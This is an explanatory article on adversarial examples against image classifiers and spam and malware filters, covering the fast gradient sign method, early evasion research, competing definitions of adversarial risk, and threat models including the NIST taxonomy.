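# Adversarial examples, threat models and the fast gradient sign method

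## What is an adversarial example, and how was the phenomenon discovered?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The designer usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph, and changes it so slightly that a person would see the same picture but the model gives it a different label. Adversarial examples matter to computer security because spammers and malware writers profit from a filter's mistakes. They matter just as much to the theory of machine learning, because a model that labels unseen photographs well but fails on a near-identical copy has probably not learned what its designers hoped. Any claim about how easy a model is to fool depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy,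 2014) introduced the best-known method for making adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient and one step.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier h takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a label h(x). For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose images are 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. The correct label of x is c(x), and the classifier errs when h(x) and c(x) differ.

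Before it returns a label, a neural network computes one score z for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … )

Each p_k lies between 0 and 1, the p_k sum to 1, and h(x) is the class with the largest p_k. For example, a toy classifier with three input values and two classes, A and B, might have the scores z_A = 2x₁ − x₂ and z_B = x₂. For x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the label is A.

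The loss J measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −ln p_y, which is near 0 when the correct label has a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. If A is the correct label in the toy case, J = −ln 0.65, or about 0.43.

Training lowers the loss J by adjusting the parameters while the inputs stay fixed. It uses backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a neural network, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers to get the derivative of J with respect to every parameter. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and continues the backward pass to the input. This gives the input gradient g, a list of d numbers, each the rate at which J changes as one input value rises. In the toy case, g = (−0.71, 0.71, 0), so lowering x₁ or raising x₂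 increases the loss. Changing x₃ has no effect because neither score depends on it.

Now add the perturbation δ = (−0.3, 0.4, 0). The changed input x' = x + δ is (0.2, 0.6, 0.9), with scores of −0.2 and 0.6. The probability of A drops to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17 and the label becomes B. How large was the change? There are three common answers:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, here 0.4.
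- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, here 0.7.

The norms differ little for three numbers but can differ widely for an image. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4, whereas changing a single pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 in all three.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

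Security researchers worked on the problem well before it came up in image recognition. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its participants, trace it to work on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which in effect adds up one weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Each alteration costs the spammer something, because a garbled advertisement sells less, and each message that gets through earns something. The spammer therefore does best to make the cheapest set of alterations that brings the sum below the threshold, unless that costs more than a delivered message is worth, in which case the spammer leaves the message unaltered. Much of the later work on images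 treats the problem the same way, but uses a norm instead of the spammer's costs.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic, so their attacker could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one a naive Bayes model and the other a maximum-entropy model (a form of logistic regression), and wrote a search that starts from one legitimate message and one piece of spam. Using a 23,000-word dictionary, the search disguised the spam with a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. When it found a disguise, the number of changes was usually within 17 per cent of the minimum possible and never more than 50 per cent above it. However, the search needed a median of 261,000 test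 messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek described a cruder attack with far fewer requirements, which pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words did not help and on average made a message look more like spam. Later work on images found the same contrast between chosen and random changes, but much sharper.

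Adversarial examples, in the usual sense, are evasion attacks. The attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only its inputs, so the attack can fool even a network trained properly on clean data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training data to make the model itself faulty. The aim may be to raise the model's error generally or to plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until the model receives an input with a chosen mark. Biggio and Roli show an example in which a backdoored network reads a marked stop sign as a speed limit.

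For some years researchers hoped that only linear models had this weakness. Biggio and Roli recall a detector of malicious PDF files, published in 2013. Its makers could get only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past a nonlinear version, and they credited its nonlinearity. But they had used an attack suited to linear classifiers. To attack a nonlinear classifier, the attacker needs to know which features matter at the particular input, and the gradient provides this information.

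Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned this into an algorithm in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted online later. The algorithm starts from a malicious sample and takes small steps that lower the classifier's score for "malicious". If a step takes the sample beyond the permitted distance from its starting point, the algorithm moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. On MNIST, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin) classified an altered "3" as a "7", although the image only weakly resembled a 7.

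Biggio and colleagues' main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the detectors judged by counting keywords. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so they allowed the attack only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector's parameters could train a substitute on 100 samples, attack the substitute, and do only slightly worse.

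Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, and the reason bears on every gradient-based attack since. For a network with one hidden layer and an output s between 0 and 1, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂x_i = s(1 − s) · Σ_k w_k a_k(1 − a_k) v_ki

where a_k is the activation of hidden unit k, v_ki is the weight from input i to that unit, and w_k is the weight from the unit to the output. When s is close to 1, the factor s(1 − s) is close to 0. For a file that the network scores as almost certainly malicious, then, the gradient nearly vanishes and the descent barely starts. Biggio and colleagues got round the flat regions with an extra term that pulled samples towards known harmless files, and with it the attack succeeded far more often. The networks' apparent robustness had come largely from the attack's failure to move.

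### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in a different way, which they reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to visualise what image-recognition networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

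The finding ran against an assumption that few people had thought to test. Small changes to a photograph do not turn one object into another, so a network that performs well on new photographs ought to give the right class a high probability everywhere in a small neighbourhood of a training image. Szegedy and colleagues searched such neighbourhoods for exceptions, which they named "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they posed the problem

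minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to h(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The second condition keeps every pixel within its legal range, so that the result is still an image. The first is harder to handle because the label jumps from one class to another, which leaves an optimiser with no gradient to follow.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

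Here J is the loss for the wrong label t, which falls as the network gives t more probability. The weight λ (c in their notation) sets how heavily distortion is penalised relative to this loss. For a fixed λ, they solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within set limits. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

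The result also depends on λ, which multiplies the size of the change δ. If λ is very large, δ stays near zero and the image keeps its label. With a very small λ, the image reaches label t but is distorted more than necessary. The best value is the largest λ whose solution still has label t. Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the minimum weight, which does not fit this formula. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the aim more clearly as solving the problem for several weights, for example by bisection, to find the one that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex. Because neural networks are not convex, the size of the δ it returns is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

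### What the 2013 experiments found

The distances were nevertheless tiny. Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network and sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. One of the networks was AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the large ImageNet collection. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, and AlexNet labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich", whatever the picture showed.

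Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, ‖δ‖₂/√d. The paper gives this definition only for its MNIST experiments, but if it also applies to AlexNet, a distortion of 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

On MNIST, the search reduced accuracy to 0 per cent at an average distortion of 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, and at 0.065 for one with two layers of 200. A distortion of 0.058 is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. Szegedy and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large. A person can hardly read the resulting digits, yet accuracy on them was still 51 per cent. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its size, and a random direction is almost never harmful. This explains how a network can do well on test images, even noisy ones, while nearly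 all of them have adversarial examples close by.

Depth was not the cause, since a plain linear softmax classifier's accuracy also fell to 0 per cent at a distortion of 0.062, about the same distortion as for the two-layer networks. Extreme weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the distortion needed to 0.14, but it also raised the classifier's error on ordinary test digits from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

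Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is roughly 790,000. At most, this suggests that small perturbations could do harm. It does not show that a harmful one exists, although a small bound would have ruled one out.

They next tested whether examples made for one network also caused errors on another, an effect that later work calls transfer. Examples made for the 100-unit network produced an error rate of 6.6 per cent on the 200-unit network, and those made for the 200-unit network produced 20.3 per cent on the 100-unit network. By comparison, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is larger than either perturbation, caused no errors on either network.

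The networks may have made the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. They then altered test images to fool A. The table gives each network's error on these images.

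| Images | Distortion | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations of the smallest size that fools A have a real but weak effect on C. This is expected, because the optimiser pushes the images only just across A's boundary, and C's boundary may lie in a slightly different place. Making the same perturbations about 40 per cent larger on average raises C's error from 5.9 to 43 per cent, while noise of equal size has almost no effect. So networks that share no training images are still partly vulnerable to the same perturbation directions. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a model they have no access to with examples made for another model, as the substitute PDF detectors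 had already suggested.

### The cost of the search, and a use for its results

L-BFGS was slow because each image requires a series of optimisations, one for every trial value of λ, and each of those takes many gradient computations. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports timings on a laptop without GPU acceleration. For a small MNIST network, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image, against 20 milliseconds for FGSM. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took more than 50 seconds, against 180 milliseconds. FGSM's perturbations were larger, however. Waiting 4 seconds per image is practical for a few examples, but at that rate all 60,000 MNIST training images would take almost three days, and the examples go out of date as soon as the network changes.

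The 2013 paper also proposed feeding adversarial examples back into training with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of these examples with the ordinary training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones made against the current network. Their 100-unit MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with about 1.6 per cent for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, later wrote that the amount of computation L-BFGS required had made extensive experiments with this kind of training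 difficult. The test errors were measured on ordinary digits, so they show that adversarial examples can help a network to generalise, but not how well the retrained network would have withstood a new attack.

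## When does a changed input count as adversarial?

When Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph invisibly and AlexNet switched from the right label to "ostrich", the network had clearly failed. It is less clear whether an input counts as adversarial if the model already had the wrong label for the original picture, or if the change turned a handwritten 3 into something people would now read as an 8, so that a new label is correct. A formal definition has to cover both cases, and the definitions in the literature differ in how they treat them.

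*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare with h(x'), the model's label for the changed input x'. All of them require x' to be within the budget ε of the original input x.

- Prediction change: h(x') ≠ h(x). The model gives x' a different label from the one it gave x.
- Corrupted instance: h(x') ≠ c(x). The model's label for x' differs from the true label of x.
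- Error region: h(x') ≠ c(x'). The model's label for x' is wrong for x' itself.

The error region is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and the attacker tries to push x into it. Under the "corrupted instance" definition, someone has damaged x, and the classifier sees only the damaged copy but should still recover the label of the original. The "prediction change" definition does not involve true labels.

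The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. If the model classifies the original input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same condition. If no permitted change alters the true label, then c(x') = c(x), so corrupted instance and error region are the same. Diochnos and colleagues call this second assumption "truth proximity". It is plausible for photographs when the budget is very small, and in some other settings the nature of the attack ensures it. For example, the spam that Lowd and Meek padded with innocent words was still spam.

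Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, wrote both assumptions into the definition. They take the true label from a reference classifier c, which for images could be human vision. For a model h, a perturbation from x to x' is adversarial only if h(x) = c(x), c(x') = c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x). If the model already had x wrong, that is an ordinary error, and if the perturbation altered the true label, the model should have changed its answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires an unchanged true label, but it counts even the zero perturbation as adversarial where the model is already wrong about x.

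### A worked example

Let x be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its true label is 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A classifier has learned the threshold 0.6 instead, so it mislabels the tenth of inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. The attacker may move x by at most 0.05. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random x has at least one adversarial x' within that distance.

Under prediction change, an input counts if the attacker can move it across the classifier's threshold, which is possible from 0.55 to 0.65. Under corrupted instance, inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 count without any change because the classifier already mislabels them, and inputs from 0.6 to 0.65 count because the attacker can move them below 0.6. The error-region definition includes all of these inputs and also those from 0.45 to 0.5, because the attacker can move them past 0.5, where the true label becomes 1 while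 the classifier still returns 0.

| Definition | Inputs that count | Risk at threshold 0.6 | Risk of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Error region | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Suggala and colleagues | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 |

The definitions disagree about individual inputs. At x = 0.58 the classifier is wrong, and moving the input to 0.61 makes it right, but the prediction-change definition still counts this move as adversarial. At x = 0.52 the classifier is also wrong, but the same definition counts the input as safe because no permitted move changes the classifier's answer. At x = 0.48 the classifier is right, but moving the input to 0.52 makes it wrong because the correct answer changes and the classifier's answer does not. Only the error-region definition counts this move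 as adversarial.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region mainly because of the right-hand column. A perfect classifier has its threshold at 0.5. When an attacker moves an input from 0.48 to 0.52, the classifier correctly changes its answer from 0 to 1. No attacker can make this classifier err, but it has a risk of 0.10 under prediction change and corrupted instance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out the same three definitions and also notes that even an ideal classifier can have adversarial examples under corrupted instance.

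*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises another puzzle about the usual definition. If x' is adversarial because it is close to x, is x also adversarial relative to x'? A change in prediction doesn't settle this, because the condition h(x') ≠ h(x) is symmetric. Only the true labels can show which prediction is wrong. The paper keeps the usual definition despite this ambiguity.

### Two measures of robustness

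Adversarial risk fixes the budget and asks how many inputs fail. One can also leave the budget open and ask how far the attacker has to go. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give both as common measures. With E for the average over inputs x and their labels y, they are

worst-case loss = E[ max J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

average smallest distance = E[ min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which x + δ is adversarial ]

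If J is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the adversarial risk in its corrupted-instance form. Szegedy and colleagues reported average distortions, which are estimates of the second kind.

For a given definition, the two measures contain related information. Write ρ(x) for the smallest distance from x to an adversarial example. An input fails at budget ε exactly when ρ(x) ≤ ε, so the risk at ε is the share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε. The share that survives is 1 − Risk(ε), and adding up the survivors over all budgets gives the average distance:

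E[ρ] = ∫ (1 − Risk(ε)) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞

Diochnos and colleagues prove the version for strings of bits, where the integral becomes a sum over the number of flipped bits. In the example with the threshold at 0.6, the error-region risk is 0.1 + 2ε until ε reaches 0.4. The average distance is 0.205 under error region, 0.255 under corrupted instance and 0.26 under prediction change.

The average distance to the nearest adversarial example can still mislead. If that distance is 0.01 for half of one model's inputs and 1 for the other half, but 0.1 for every input of a second model, the first model's average is about five times as large. Yet at a budget of 0.05, adversarial examples exist for half of the first model's inputs and none of the second's. The average also becomes infinite if some share of the inputs has no adversarial example at any distance, as with a perfect classifier under the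 error-region definition. The median, which Carlini and colleagues mention as an alternative, stays finite as long as more than half of the inputs have an adversarial example.

Both measures usually take too much computation to calculate exactly, so researchers run an attack and report what it finds. The result underestimates the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst perturbation, and overestimates the distance if it misses the nearest one. Either error makes the model look more robust than it is.

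Adversarial risk also ignores how common harmful perturbations are around an input, since a single one is enough to count as a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that this is the wrong measure when the perturbations come from noise rather than an adversary. In their example, a network that reads medical scans might withstand every allowed perturbation on 80 per cent of scans but often fail under random noise on the other 20 per cent, leading to many wrong diagnoses. They would prefer a network that withstands 95 per cent of random perturbations overall, even if an adversary could fool it on many more scans. Their measure averages the loss over random perturbations, and they offer it as a complement to adversarial risk.

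Adversarial risk also applies to models that predict a number instead of a label. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies predictors that return a band of values, and counts a failure when the band does not contain all of a chosen region around a data point. Suppose the band covers all outputs within 1 of 2u, where u is the input. The data point with u = 3 and output 6.5 lies inside it. If an attacker lowers u to 2.7, the centre of the band drops to 5.4 and 6.5 falls outside. This example fits the corrupted-instance idea, because the old output remains the right answer. But the region may also include changed outputs, so the designer can specify which outputs may accompany a changed input.

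### A rule with too many conditions

In the threshold example, the definitions differ by a few hundredths. Diochnos and colleagues found much larger gaps for monotone conjunctions, rules that return "yes" only if every bit on a chosen list is 1. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the size of a change is the number of bits the attacker flips.

Write |h| for the number of variables in the learned rule and |c| for the number in the true one. The average number of flips needed to change the prediction is

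|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

The first term comes from the strings that give "no". About half of the listed bits are 0 in a random string, and the attacker has to flip all of those 0s to get a "yes". The small second term comes from the rare strings that already give "yes", where a single flip is enough. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average number of flips lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Under the error-region definition, it is at most 1 plus the smaller of |h| and |c|, provided the two rules differ.

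Suppose now that the true rule has 5 variables and the learned rule has 100. Prediction-change robustness is then 50 bits, but error-region robustness is at most 6. For example, if the 100 variables include the 5 correct ones, an attacker can set those 5 bits to 1, which takes 2.5 flips on average. The true answer is then "yes", but the learned rule almost certainly still returns "no" because of its 95 superfluous conditions. Corrupted-instance robustness in this case is about 48.5 bits, so it obscures the weakness almost as much as prediction-change robustness does. The learned rule would also do well in an ordinary test, since it is wrong on only about 3 per cent of random strings.

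Diochnos and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 100-bit strings. One standard learning algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 variables to be 1, then drops any variable that is 0 in a positive training example. If the true rule has 20 or more variables, a random string almost never satisfies it, so the 7,232 training examples nearly always included no positive ones and the learned rule kept all 100 variables. Robustness was about 50 bits under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, whatever the true rule, but about half the number of variables in the true rule under the error-region definition. With a second algorithm, which learned rules with only a handful of variables, the three definitions gave nearly the same robustness when the true rule had 20 or more variables. The choice of definition therefore matters most when a model has learned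 a rule much more restrictive than the true one.

A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk, but an almost perfect one can have a high risk. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for random bit strings of large length n, about 1.17√n flips per string are enough to move half of all inputs into the error region of any classifier that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. For 10,000 bits that is 117 flips, or little more than 1 per cent of the string. The proof uses the fact that, among all sets of a given size, balls have the fewest neighbours, and expanding even a small ball by about √n flips fills half the space. Photographs are very different from random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues do not claim that the bound applies to them.

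### Why experiments use the old label

Most experiments nevertheless use the corrupted-instance form. A test set has a label for x but not for the x' that an attack produces, and people cannot label every candidate an attack tries. Wang and colleagues call the error-region condition "typically not measurable" for this reason and use the corrupted-instance form instead. Liu (2026) compares all three forms in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* and chooses corrupted instance for the same reason.

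Prediction change would be even easier to apply, as it needs no labels. But Wang and colleagues reject it as a measure of a whole network's robustness, because a network that gives every picture the same wrong label never changes its prediction and so would count as perfectly robust.

Judging an attack against the starting input's label has since become the convention. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found common rules in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives an input from the data, may perturb it within a norm budget, and succeeds if the model's answer differs from the label of the starting input. *SDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness, uses the same condition for success.

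Papers still differ on how to treat inputs that the model already misclassified. Carlini and colleagues note that many require the original to be classified correctly, while others require only a changed prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires a correct prediction on x and a different one on x', so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree. The choice affects published figures because, without such a requirement, adversarial risk includes ordinary error and can never fall below it. In the threshold example, the corrupted-instance risk of 0.15 includes 0.10 of ordinary error, and the attacker causes only the remaining 0.05.

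Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions can serve as approximations when c(x') is unknown, but they object to treating an approximation as the definition. The distinction makes no difference while truth proximity holds, but it becomes important if permitted changes can alter the true label. Suggala and colleagues reproduce altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images whose true labels seem to have changed.

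### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

The definitions matter for a claim that attracted much attention in 2018, that a model may have to give up accuracy to become robust. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Tsipras and others proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict under a corrupted-instance definition.

A small change to the threshold example produces such a conflict. Suppose the inputs are no longer uniformly distributed: 8 per cent fall between 0.45 and 0.50, 5 per cent between 0.50 and 0.55, and 1 per cent between 0.55 and 0.60. The perfect classifier, with its threshold at 0.50, makes no ordinary errors and has a corrupted-instance risk of 13 per cent. Moving the threshold to 0.55 raises the ordinary error rate to 5 per cent but lowers the risk to 6 per cent, because few inputs lie near the new threshold. Anyone comparing the two classifiers by corrupted-instance risk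 would choose the worse one and conclude that greater robustness requires lower accuracy. Under the error-region definition, the same move raises the risk from 0 to 14 per cent.

Suggala and colleagues argue that the conflict is an illusion of this kind. If two nearby points have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and the older definitions penalise it for doing so. In their first theorem, a designer minimises ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial risk under their stricter definition. If the reference classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always returns the more probable label and so has the lowest possible error, then the designer's best choice is Bayes optimal too. This is because the reference classifier also has zero adversarial risk, since input changes that alter its own answer do not count. It therefore minimises both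 terms at once, so there is no trade-off between them.

Without the condition on the true label, the result holds only if no input lies within ε of a point with a different true label. In the uneven example, 13 per cent of inputs lie within ε of such a point, so the result does not hold.

Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the input's true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. In one case Liu describes, the classes are so close together that an attacker can turn each input into one from the opposite class. A model's accuracy under attack is then 1 minus its ordinary accuracy, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. All of these perturbations are relevant, and the conflict arises whatever the model, because it comes from the distance between the classes.

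Another of Liu's examples, taken from earlier work, is harder to judge. One model uses a single feature that the attacker cannot alter and is right, say, 90 per cent of the time. Another averages many other features and is right 99 per cent of the time, but the attacker can shift all of those features to values typical of the opposite class. Under attack, the first model stays at 90 per cent and the second drops to 1 per cent. If the original label is still correct, the second model is far less robust. But someone who saw only the altered input would usually do best to guess the opposite class, so most of these perturbations would not count as adversarial against a Bayes-optimal reference.

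Suggala and colleagues' theorem lets the designer choose from all possible classifiers and assumes full knowledge of the data distribution, whereas real training uses a finite sample and one type of network. If the reference classifier is not Bayes optimal, the conflict returns, because one term then favours the most accurate classifier and the other the reference. They note that ordinary training would be enough to find a robust classifier if only one Bayes-optimal rule exists, but they show that adversarial training is still needed. Ordinary data give no information about inputs that never occur naturally, and an altered photograph may well be such an input.

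A new definition cannot remove every measured conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* reports that models with better results under attack often have lower test accuracy. When the permitted changes do not alter the true label, the corrupted-instance risk and the stricter risk differ only by the ordinary error, so a conflict in that case needs another explanation, such as too little data or an unsuitable type of model. The theorem refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict in principle, but it does not make it easy to achieve both.

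### Adversarial by intent

All of these definitions begin with an original x, but real attackers often have none. For example, a spammer trying to get an advertisement past a filter may draw it as a picture from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues therefore adopt a broader definition, which they credit to Goodfellow and others, under which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. The input counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because of any special property of the input itself.

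This definition covers more than small perturbations. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to escape a copyright detector, since viewers who haven't paid will tolerate visible changes. A thief can hold any face or mask in front of a stolen phone to try to unlock it. The definition also applies outside machine learning, since camouflage or a good disguise can deceive a hand-written program or a human guard.

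Without an original input x, h(x) and c(x) are undefined, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions cannot be stated. The error-region condition, h(x') ≠ c(x'), still applies because it depends only on the input the model receives. The definition by intent is the closest to this condition, but it has no budget and requires that an attacker supplied the input. Under that definition, a photograph that the model misclassifies is an attack only if an attacker chose and submitted it, and is otherwise an ordinary error.

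The definition is too broad to measure robustness. If attackers may submit anything, a single misclassified input lets them succeed every time, so a model that errs once in a million inputs fares no better than one that errs on every second input. To distinguish between such models, researchers have to state what the attacker wants, knows and can submit.

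## What does a threat model say about the attacker's goal and knowledge?

If the makers of a classifier say only that it is robust to adversarial examples, nobody can check the claim. A critic might fool the classifier by painting over half of a picture, but the makers could reply that they never meant changes that large, and they could dismiss any other attack in the same way. If they did mean robustness to any input, one ordinary mistake would refute them. Carlini and colleagues make this point in terms of falsifiability, the requirement that some experiment could contradict a scientific claim. They argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

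Stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance also limits which attacks a critic can use to refute a robustness claim. Suppose a classifier's makers claim that it is robust to changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5. If a critic changes every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.1, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5. If the classifier then fails, the critic may have learned something important about its usefulness, but hasn't disproved the claim, because the change is larger than the claim covers.

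The right threat model depends on why someone is testing. The operator of a private spam filter may care only about spammers who cannot see how it works. The designers of a self-driving car's vision system may have no particular attacker in mind but still want to know the worst that can happen. Random testing can easily miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. The designers can instead test against an imaginary attacker who searches for the fault, and it makes sense to give that attacker every advantage.

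### Which errors count as success

The usual goals are conditions on h(x'):

- Untargeted: h(x') ≠ c(x), the corrupted-instance condition. Any wrong label will do.
- Targeted: h(x') = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.
- Source-to-target: c(x) = s and h(x') = t. The attacker cares only about inputs from class s, and wants them to receive label t.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the first two conditions. The third term is used in different ways, and Carlini and colleagues treat "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for the same kind of attack.

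With ten classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of nine wrong labels, so the nearest untargeted adversarial example is never further away than the nearest targeted one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured the difference in *ZOO* with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change. The attack succeeded every time for both goals. On CIFAR-10, its average change was 0.18 for untargeted attacks and 0.38 for targeted ones.

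A malware detector has only two labels, so each file has only one possible wrong label and the first two conditions coincide. The source class still matters, because someone who writes malware wants the detector to call a malicious file harmless and gains nothing when it calls a harmless file malicious. In a hypothetical test on 500 files of each kind, an attack might make the detector mislabel 400 of the harmless files but only 10 of the malicious ones. The detector's accuracy under untargeted attack would be 59 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the malware would get through. An attacker who wants the detector to block a competitor's program would find the same detector very easy to exploit.

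### The NIST taxonomy

These goals are all integrity violations in the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025) lists three goals for attacks on systems that predict or classify. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to stop other people from getting timely and reliable service. In a privacy compromise, the attacker tries to extract information about the training data or the model, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training set. In an integrity violation, the category that includes adversarial examples, the attacker tries to make the system produce the outputs the attacker wants instead of the ones it should produce. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse.

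They also list six capabilities.

| Capability | What it covers | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training samples | Data poisoning |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs to a finished model | Evasion |
| Label limit | Poisoning samples without choosing their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
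| Source code control | Changing the learning code or its libraries | Planting a backdoor |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the outputs | Black-box evasion |

"Label limit" is in the list, but it is a restriction on the attacker rather than a capability. An evasion attack requires testing data control, and an attacker who cannot see inside the model usually needs query access as well. A backdoor attack normally requires control of both the training data and the test inputs.

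The taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues count the training data as part of full knowledge, so an attacker who has the parameters but not the data is gray-box. Carlini and colleagues require only complete knowledge of the model and its parameters for a white-box attack. The difference rarely matters for evasion, because the attacker can compute the input gradient from the parameters without the training data.

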